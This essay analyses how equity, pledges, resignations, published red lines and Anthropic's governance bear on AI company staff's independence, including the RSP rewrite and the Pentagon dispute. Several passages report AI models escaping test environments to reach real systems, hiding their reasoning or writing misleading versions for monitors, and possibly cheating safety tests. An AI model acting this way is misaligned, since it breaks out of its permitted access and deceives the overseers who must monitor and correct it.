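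### Shares that carry votes

Holden Karnofsky faced a similar question earlier. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. When he was leaving its leadership to work on policy, a reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose most from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would try to turn the Anthropic shares into cash.

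Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, and that the decision was hers. The shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating them could affect who governed Anthropic. Selling them would also do little to make him more impartial, because he would still be married to the company's president. He added that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the shares' value if it had any effect.

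The argument about votes was reasonable when he made it, but Anthropic has since separated its founders' votes from most of their wealth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held jointly by the founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A founder can give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how the special share's votes are cast, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

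Karnofsky was right that a sale would not have made him impartial, but it would still have usefully reduced his conflict of interest. His public positions are better evidence because outsiders can check them, although arguing for a pause doesn't lower the value of a shareholder's stake until a pause begins to look likely. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Daniela Amodei's declared holding includes about 264,500 options and stock units belonging to her spouse. At $83 each, they would be worth about $22 million before subtracting the cost of exercising the options.

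### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI showed that an employer can use equity against people who have already left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He then refused to sign its exit agreement.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. The company's exit paperwork gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their units, including vested ones. The release came with a secret non-disparagement agreement that had no end date, and anyone who signed and later broke it could also lose their units. OpenAI also controlled who could take part in the occasional sales where staff turned units into money, so a critic might keep her units but never be able to sell them.

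Kokotajlo said that his vested units were worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. On 17 May the news site Vox revealed the arrangement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, with Altman's signature, that included the powers to cancel units. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. It also told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, and Kokotajlo kept his.

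Kokotajlo's refusal meets the definition of "held". A powerful company wanted his silence, and he refused to promise it even though he expected to lose a lot of money. William Saunders was right that OpenAI backed down because of publicity, but that publicity depended on someone being free to talk, and Kokotajlo was one of the few who were, since the threat had worked on others.

It is unclear from this case whether his shares affected his judgement while he worked there. But the case shows an advantage of cash pay that Scholl did not mention, which is that the employer has no shares it can threaten to take back.

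### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he called their safety work inadequate against the pressure on the companies, but not fake. He said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

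Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any shares vest, and Coxon left after four, he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he expected a company under pressure to race to start cutting corners. He still owned equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which gave him a stake in the success of a company he had just accused.

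The length of Coxon's stay at Anthropic is disputed. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he joined only in July, and critics who say he spent six weeks there. If they are right, he left more than two months before he would have received his first shares. Nobody has published what those shares would have been worth.

Giving up his Anthropic shares helped Coxon mainly in answering sceptics. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that some people see the companies' warnings as a way of making their products look all-powerful, and that Coxon insisted his fears were not a marketing stunt. That is more convincing from someone who holds no shares. Yet paddo credits the enormous audience for Coxon's posts to the colleagues who backed him up. They still worked for the companies and so had something to lose. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's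 research on alignment science, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. According to paddo, it told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. That weekend Amodei also published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower AI development and proposing regulation. In paddo's reading, the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,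 accepted that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but observed that Amodei was winning the race he proposed to slow and was about to take his company public.

It is hard to show that the resignation changed anything Anthropic did. Amodei may already have been planning the essay. By late October, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Its shares began trading ten weeks after Coxon left. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the posts by promising a bill to pause AI development, though he had already been drafting one.

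Coxon's case doesn't test Scholl's proposal, because he built models rather than evaluating them, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic threatened him or tried to buy his silence. He left even though the vesting schedule gave him a reason to wait two months. That is to his credit, but one early departure is weak evidence of how people behave after four years of grants.

### Pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have kept their shares and promised to give most of them away. Each owns about 240 million shares, and Anthropic set the price at $83 per share when it sold shares to the public in November (Anthropic, 2026).

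Value of each founder's shares = 240 million × $83 ≈ $19.9 billion

Amount pledged = 80% × $19.9 billion ≈ $15.9 billion

Amount left = $19.9 billion − $15.9 billion ≈ $4.0 billion

The pledge comes to $112 billion for all seven together, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

A founder who carries out the pledge gives up four fifths of their stake and keeps about 48 million shares. The share price closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and at $87.64 four days later, which reduced the value of those 48 million shares by about $460 million, to $4.2 billion. It is unclear whether $4 billion biases a person any less than $20 billion does, since a founder could not easily spend even the smaller sum.

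The pledge is also weak as a commitment. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients, and one who changed their mind would face no penalty beyond embarrassment. Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity until the donor recommends where it should go. Lichtenberg notes that Amodei no longer owns those shares, though he still votes them. They make up about 2% of the total listed under his name.

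Amodei argued for the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay, on the ground that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects. The founders did not offer the pledge as a cure for conflicts of interest and may never have meant it as a safeguard, and it is untested as one.

Employees can commit themselves more firmly by making a legally binding pledge to donate shares. One wrote in the discussion with Carlsmith that they had pledged half of theirs this way, the most that Anthropic would match. About half the staff take part in the donation scheme, according to Canelakes, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff.

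When a company matches pledged shares, it can give employees more reason to protect the share price. Suppose an early employee with $10 million of shares pledges half and the company adds $15 million. Charities are then due $20 million and she keeps $5 million. If a damning safety report halved the share price, she would lose $2.5 million and the charities would lose $10 million. Without the pledge, she would have lost $5 million. If she cares about the charities' money as much as her own, the pledge has raised the loss she cares about to $12.5 million, two and a half times what it was. Pledging therefore protects a selfish evaluator better than an altruistic one, and people who join AI companies because they care about safety are more likely to be altruists.

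The charities could end this exposure by selling the shares as soon as the rules allow, and a donor who worries about her own judgement could ask them to. Many early employees have probably done the reverse, according to a colleague, and used the proceeds of earlier share sales to exercise more of their options so that they could give more later. Anthropic itself has put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, and Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in value above a set baseline. People who hope to benefit from that fund also have a reason to want a higher share price.

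### Sales and recusal

Selling shares and holding the cash or a broad fund removes the conflict more completely than pledging them, but staff have had few chances to do so. A private company decides when its employees may sell. Now that Anthropic has listed, a lockup bars most holders from selling for up to 180 days and the founders for up to a year, though some of the founders' shares become eligible for release about halfway through. Existing shareholders sold about 23.6 million shares in the November offering. Even if all of these had come from the founders, they would have sold only 1.4% of their shares.

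The law also makes it difficult to sell equity after a late change of heart. An evaluator who knows that a model has failed an unpublished safety test cannot legally sell her shares before the public finds out, because that would be insider trading. American securities rules let her commit to a schedule of sales, which a broker carries out regardless of what she later learns, but she must set it up before she has such knowledge. She can cancel the schedule, but changing it starts a new waiting period. This is about as close as an employee can get to a binding commitment with ordinary paperwork.

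Recusal means keeping the shares and staying out of the decision. Karnofsky did something similar when he moved to a role with no authority over grants. OpenAI took a similar approach in May 2024, when it signed a deal with Reddit, in which Altman was a large shareholder. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal. Recusal works when the conflict concerns one transaction and somebody else is free to decide. It makes little sense for a safety evaluator, because her job is to make decisions about her employer's models and she would have to stay out of all of them.

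### Staying without shares

Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up money, or offered to, when they left. By then they had made up their minds about their employers, and their shares had not been enough to keep them. People who stayed or kept quiet because of their shares have no reason to announce it. The two cases therefore show that some people will sacrifice equity for their principles, but we can't tell from them how many people won't.

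Refusing shares on the day of joining has a different purpose. It is meant to protect the newcomer's everyday judgement for years, but she has to refuse before she knows what she is giving up. She would also have to keep refusing, since a company that values her can offer shares again every year.

Altman is the best-known person to run an AI company without shares in it. He told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned enough to pay for health insurance. That was true of direct ownership, but he later acknowledged a very small stake held through a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. He has said he took no equity because of an early rule that most board members must have no financial interest in the company. OpenAI's board discussed giving him shares in 2024, but he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. By September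 2026 OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market. American companies must publish what their chief executive owns when they list, so the prospectus should show any later grant.

Altman's example offers little support for the idea that a leader without equity will be more cautious. His critics accuse OpenAI of racing as hard as any of its rivals. But he had a fortune from other investments, some of them in companies that stood to gain from OpenAI's growth, and running OpenAI brought him power and fame even without equity. His staff and investors owned equity and could press him to protect its value. There is no publicly known decision in which his lack of shares clearly changed the outcome, so the idea remains untested in his case.

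Nobody who judges the safety of models is publicly known to have refused equity and stayed. Carlsmith considered refusing but accepted the shares. The colleague who answered Scholl thought seriously about never taking possession of theirs, mostly so that there would be one employee nobody could suspect of being biased by equity, but did not go through with it. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, but they are overseers rather than staff. Someone may have declined quietly, and their judgement may be better for it, but this can't reassure outsiders who don't know about it.

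A company could settle much of this by adopting Scholl's proposal for all its evaluators and publishing the terms. The policy would first be seriously tested when an evaluator advised against a launch the company badly wanted.

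## Red lines published in advance: which were kept and which were rewritten

An evaluator who takes all her pay in cash can advise against a launch without losing money, but the company can still ignore her advice. If it does, she has to decide whether to stay. A published red line should settle that decision in advance, in terms that other people can check.

Whether it does depends on the wording. Saunders lists signs that people at an AI company can no longer uphold their principles, and the first is that others are keeping them in the dark about important information. An employee could turn that sign into a red line in either of these ways:

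- Vague: "I will leave if the company keeps me in the dark about safety."
- Precise: "I will resign within 30 days if the company releases a new model, or starts using it internally, before my team has seen the full results of its safety tests."

Suppose the company launches a model on a Friday. Her team received a two-page summary on Thursday, and the full results arrive three weeks later. Her manager apologises and says the summary covered everything important. She can agree with him and stay under the vague line, and nobody could show that she had broken her word. If she published the precise line, she must resign within 30 days of the launch, and everybody on her team knows it.

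The words "or starts using it internally" matter too, because if her line mentioned only releases, the company could run its most dangerous model for years without crossing it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, for Axios, that staff at both companies have been debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and keep them for internal use. A precise line covers only what its author thought of, so she will have to look for gaps like this one and close them before they matter.

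### Conditions for leaving

Few AI company employees have said publicly, in advance, what would make them resign, and the existing statements are much closer to vague than precise.

Saunders offers the fullest advice. He says people should write down when they would stop racing and have a plan for stopping. His other warning signs include being isolated from power, seeing bad decisions go uncorrected, and distrusting leaders whom nobody can hold to account. He thinks leaving is the safest default for someone who sees these signs and isn't sure what to do. But Saunders published his principles after leaving OpenAI, so they never bound him while he worked there. He describes a gradual departure, in which he proposed ideas, felt ignored, lost trust in the leadership and eventually felt he had to go. If he had written down a line beforehand, he might have known when he had reached that point.

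One of Saunders's models is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from the Manhattan Project once it became clear that Hitler would not get an atomic bomb. If you join a project to beat a particular rival, you can say in advance what would remove your reason for being there. Many people work at AI companies because they think a less careful competitor would otherwise win. Saunders suggests two conditions that would undermine this reason: a lead so large that there is no need to go faster, or a change in either side that makes your side's victory less valuable. An employee could put a number on the first, but she would need reliable information about competitors to know when it had been met.

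When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he named two conditions under which he might leave. He had agreed with the company that it would approve what he published about his work there, and that he could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke for himself. If he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted to do, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. And if he came to believe that working there was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and go. Outsiders can partly check the first condition by reading what he publishes, but the second depends entirely on his own later judgement.

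Carlsmith deliberately left that judgement free. He did not want to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he saw too little reason to distrust his future conclusions. This is a fair answer to the danger of committing oneself without knowing enough, but it gives up a red line's protection against co-optation. There is no public sign that either condition has come up, so both are untested.

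He also wrote that Anthropic might at some point have to drop out of the race alone, because that would be the right thing to do. A reader asked what conditions would justify this, and quoted an interview in which Rob Wiblin asked Holden Karnofsky a similar question. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, said he would want no part in an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve. Governments and other companies might be persuaded to act, or they might laugh and carry on. He did not think he could "draw a line in the sand" at a particular test result.

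He is right that the value of a pause depends on how others respond, and nobody can predict that years ahead. But the unclear cases are probably the ones that matter most, and in those cases his approach leaves everything to the judgement of people who by then have a lot to lose. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Honest researchers could argue for months about whether this behaviour is a concrete sign of bad intent.

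### Letters and joint pledges

Employees who resign together are more likely to change a company's plans than one who resigns alone. If a team of 40 engineers could finish training a model even if any five of them left, an engineer who quits alone gives up her job and delays nothing. But each engineer could promise to stop work if the company crosses a stated line, on condition that at least 20 have made the same promise. Nobody would then risk acting alone, and the company would have to take the promise seriously once the twentieth person signed.

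AI company staff have signed letters together, but the largest recent one contains no such promise. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed. The signatories argue that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They do not say what they will do if the government refuses.

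Signing took little courage, at least at some companies, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan signed too. Their signatures also make the letter a more useful statement of what the industry believes. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

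Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a bolder text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A ban would stop much of what their employers are trying to do, so signing may have lost them some goodwill at work. But the statement is also a demand for other people to act. Carlsmith had not signed when a reader asked him about it. He supported the right kind of ban but wanted to think harder about what sort of public support it should require.

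Saunders recalls that in 1945 the physicist Leo Szilárd and other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb until Japan had received public terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. They gave the petition to James Byrnes to pass on, but it never reached Truman, and the general in charge of the bomb project looked for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. Because the petition was a request, officials could leave it unanswered.

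### The doubts of November 2026

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff who understood the consequences of a release feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt that their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

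OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

A personal red line should matter in these circumstances, but Mills describes private fears and internal arguments, not people resigning or refusing work under a condition they had announced. One fairly innocent explanation is that the companies had not released the models in question, so an employee whose red line was an unsafe release had no reason to leave yet. Other employees may never have set a line, or may be staying to prevent something worse.

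An earlier event would have tested a broader red line. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, two current employees publicly agreed with his warning but stayed at the company. They may have had excellent reasons to stay, but outsiders can't tell whether they had changed their minds about what they would tolerate, because neither is known to have stated a limit beforehand.

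Red lines that depend on safety tests may also fail because a model could cheat on the tests. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people will be able to trick them. If an employee has promised to leave when a model fails its safety test, an unsafe model that cheats may never trigger that promise. She could instead promise to leave if the company goes ahead without showing that its tests would catch a model trying to cheat.

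### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some employees may have set no red line of their own because their company had already published one. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. A company that attracts recruits with a responsible practice also gives them a reason to leave if it abandons that practice.

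Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the promise also covered deployment. Anthropic defined the lower levels in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, to fill in once it knew more about such models.

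The policy's lower levels seem to have changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company introduced its level 3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a post explaining its later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards.

That same month, Anthropic also weakened the part of the level 3 standard that dealt with protecting models from theft. The only insiders this part had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes a minor revision that excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally. Anthropic bent the standard by narrowing it in the month it had to start meeting it, though the change may have been sensible, since insiders of either kind are hard to stop.

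Anthropic made a larger change in late February 2026, when it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained the promise to pause. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the old policy's thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

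The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic says that, "rather than being hard commitments", these are public goals that it will grade itself on. The company must also publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic's models at the time did not require such a review.

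Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its models had come close to thresholds, but the available tests could not settle whether they had passed them. Second, the US government had moved away from regulating AI for safety and towards competitiveness and economic growth. Third, some of the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

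Firstpost cites a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" as well as the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to Ulysses.

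Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Mowshowitz reported that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and that many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but none that would interfere much with its business. Mowshowitz also asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

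Anthropic had promised to pause building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that promise, partly because it expected to be unable to build the required safeguards alone, and went on to train more powerful models. Nobody can prove that the old policy would have stopped any particular model, because Anthropic had never settled what level 4 required.

### What Anthropic promises now

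In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so this was not a commitment. By the autumn, according to its prospectus, it was willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

Anthropic went slightly further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 extra employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try this itself for 14 days, less than a quarter of the shorter period.

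The six-week delay is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would keep a promise that its shareholders disliked. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic had published no condition that required it. Investors did not seem to punish the company, whose shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Still, a delay that long could be expensive for a company in a close race, and Anthropic did not need other developers to agree to it first.

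Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This condition has a date but no published standard for what counts as satisfactory progress. In his essay, he calls a full pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is also a red line, but only Anthropic can say whether it has been crossed, and to conclude that it had, the company would have to change its mind about the premise of its business.

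The roadmap has clearer targets. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to match or beat, by 1 January 2027, the combined efforts of outside participants to find ways around the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of results from outsiders seeking rewards. The goal was demanding and measurable, but the company set it and graded it, and would have faced only embarrassment for missing it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that another goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, is due by 15 January 2027.

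In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds to Amodei's statement that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the short term, but says that at other times it does not. On this view, we can't predict what Anthropic will do next from its good intentions, and the old promise to pause would have helped us predict it.

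### The dispute with the Department of Defense

Anthropic was much less flexible with the US military. It signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense in July 2025, but the two sides then disagreed about how the department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

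In February 2026 President Donald Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Amodei still refused to back down. The label allows the Defense Department to remove Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

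Anthropic was worth $380 billion that month, so the whole contract equaled about 0.05% of its value. The company could lose much more than the contract, because contractors may find it easier to drop Claude completely than to keep it out of their military work. A public accusation from the president could also frighten other customers. Amodei could not have known in February how much damage would follow.

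The government had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one, which left the restrictions on military work in place. Anthropic said that it disagreed and was considering further review.

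Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, found that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. A company that will enforce its red lines is a less dependable supplier for any customer who may want to cross them. Other AI companies can now see that a court has accepted this as a reason to exclude a supplier.

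Anthropic kept this red line through seven months of punishment, even though a very powerful customer wanted the company to drop it. Its refusal may also have pleased employees and customers who dislike military AI, so the case doesn't prove that Anthropic would have acted the same way without other incentives. But AI companies have kept few commitments under pressure this strong.

### Why one line held and the other did not

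The same leaders ran the company in both cases, which were only a few days or weeks apart. Some of the difference probably comes from the source of the pressure. The Pentagon was an outsider making a demand, and Anthropic's staff could recognise it as one. With the RSP, Anthropic's own people came to think, over two and a half years and without any threat, that the promise to pause no longer made sense. Insider co-optation usually works through this kind of gradual change of mind, and red lines may protect people less well against it than against outside threats.

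The triggers also differed. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic could either agree or refuse. The company did not have to settle when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance or when a weapon is "fully" autonomous to know that the department was asking it to give up both limits. Under the RSP, it had to use tests that gave no clear answer to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the people who interpreted those tests worked for the company that wanted to continue.

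Anthropic could have changed its position in either case. Its leaders could have given in to the Pentagon on any day of the dispute, but everyone would have known that the Pentagon had won. They needed nobody else's agreement to drop the promise to pause, which they had made to the public, and the public had no way to enforce it. The promise lacked three of the four conditions that made Ulysses' plan work: a trigger that outsiders could verify, a penalty large enough to matter, and an enforcer who would lose by letting the company break it.

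A lasting red line should name an event that another party has to bring about in public, such as signing a contract, launching a product or dismissing an auditor. Red lines about dangerous capabilities are harder to write because those capabilities emerge gradually, inside the company, so an outside judge named in advance needs to decide whether the line has been crossed.

### Changing a promise when the facts change

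Anthropic's defenders can argue that keeping the promise would have been irresponsible. The promise was written for chatbots, before anyone knew how hard it would be to measure dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic had stopped alone, less careful companies might have taken the lead, leaving it with less influence and no access to the most advanced models for its safety research. Anthropic also changed the policy openly and gave its reasons before it reached the higher levels, instead of keeping the old wording and quietly ignoring it.

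Some of this is persuasive, since Anthropic did learn that its thresholds were ambiguous, and a company should rewrite a threshold that nobody can apply. But Anthropic also removed the promise to pause, which was not the ambiguous part. It could have kept that promise and let outside reviewers decide when it applied. The post announcing version 3.0 describes outside reviews that lead to publication, but doesn't mention a pause if the reviewers are alarmed.

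The argument that one company can't meet the highest standards alone is weaker, because Anthropic had anticipated this problem. Its own post says it recognised, when it wrote the original policy, that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that governments would help by then. When they didn't, the company faced the situation a promise to pause is meant for, with powerful models on the way and the safeguards not ready.

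The argument about competitors has some force, but Anthropic's own success has weakened it. Pausing does little to slow the frontier when a company is behind, but might slow it considerably when the company leads. Amodei writes that being ahead "accelerates the field". How long a pause would delay the frontier depends on how close the next company is and whether it also slows down. Anthropic would need to publish an estimate of that delay before outsiders could judge whether pausing alone is futile.

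The defence would be weaker if the revisions had mostly made life easier for the company, but the record is mixed. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed tests were worse. In March 2025 it made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for help with state weapons programmes. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in outside reviews. However, the promise it removed was potentially the most expensive one to keep.

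A company can leave room to change its mind without making its promises worthless if it commits to publishing any weakening of its policy six months before the change takes effect. If the RSP had contained such a clause, the promise to pause would have stayed in force until 24 August 2026 and covered every model Anthropic trained before then. The delay would not stop leaders who are determined to drop a promise, but it would give employees who had joined because of that promise time to object, organise or find another job before it lapsed.

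## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: its powers and its record

After a notice period ends, a company's leaders can still drop a promise unless somebody with power over them stops them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has that role. It has five seats, and its members own no shares in the company and elect most of its directors. Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023 and described it as an experiment. The company listed on the stock market in November 2026 with the Trust still in place, so members of the public can now buy its shares but have almost no say in choosing its board.

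### The 2023 design

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors, can remove or sue them, and often pay them partly in shares. When it announced the Trust, Anthropic argued that these arrangements push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves through contracts, but people who might be harmed by a dangerous AI model usually have no contract with its developer. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors were free to weigh the public's interests against profit, but they were not accountable to anyone who wanted them to do so.

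Anthropic created the Trust to fill that gap. It issued a new class of shares, Class T, which only the Trust holds and which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original timetable. All three drafted the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers. The Trust would first elect one of five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased in this power partly to leave time to correct mistakes, and partly because it thought young companies work best with few people to consult.

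Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can serve more than one term. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the first chair and still holds the post. Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, but the company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect a customer's confidential data. Trustees hold no equity, according to Anthropic (2026), but the 2023 announcement set no such condition for the directors whom the trustees elect.

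Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows. Its trustees must serve a purpose, which is to ensure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Most trusts instead benefit particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but they do not list the public.

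Anthropic also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust, including the trustees' powers, without the trustees' consent. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but called this arrangement a "failsafe" because people rarely get such a design right on the first try. The required majority grows as the Trust gains power, though the announcement gave no percentages.

A precommitment like Ulysses' needs an enforcer who would be worse off for releasing the person bound. The trustees don't profit from a launch, so they have no financial reason to allow one. But they also lose little, apart from some of their reputation, if they fail to object. The shareholders who could overrule them do profit from a launch.

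### Five kinds of share

Anthropic describes five kinds of share in its prospectus. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains who holds most of them.

| Share | Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, the founders and others | One vote per share on general matters, up to 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
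| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| Class F (a single share) | The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including elections for the directors the Trust does not choose | No |
| Class T (a single share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

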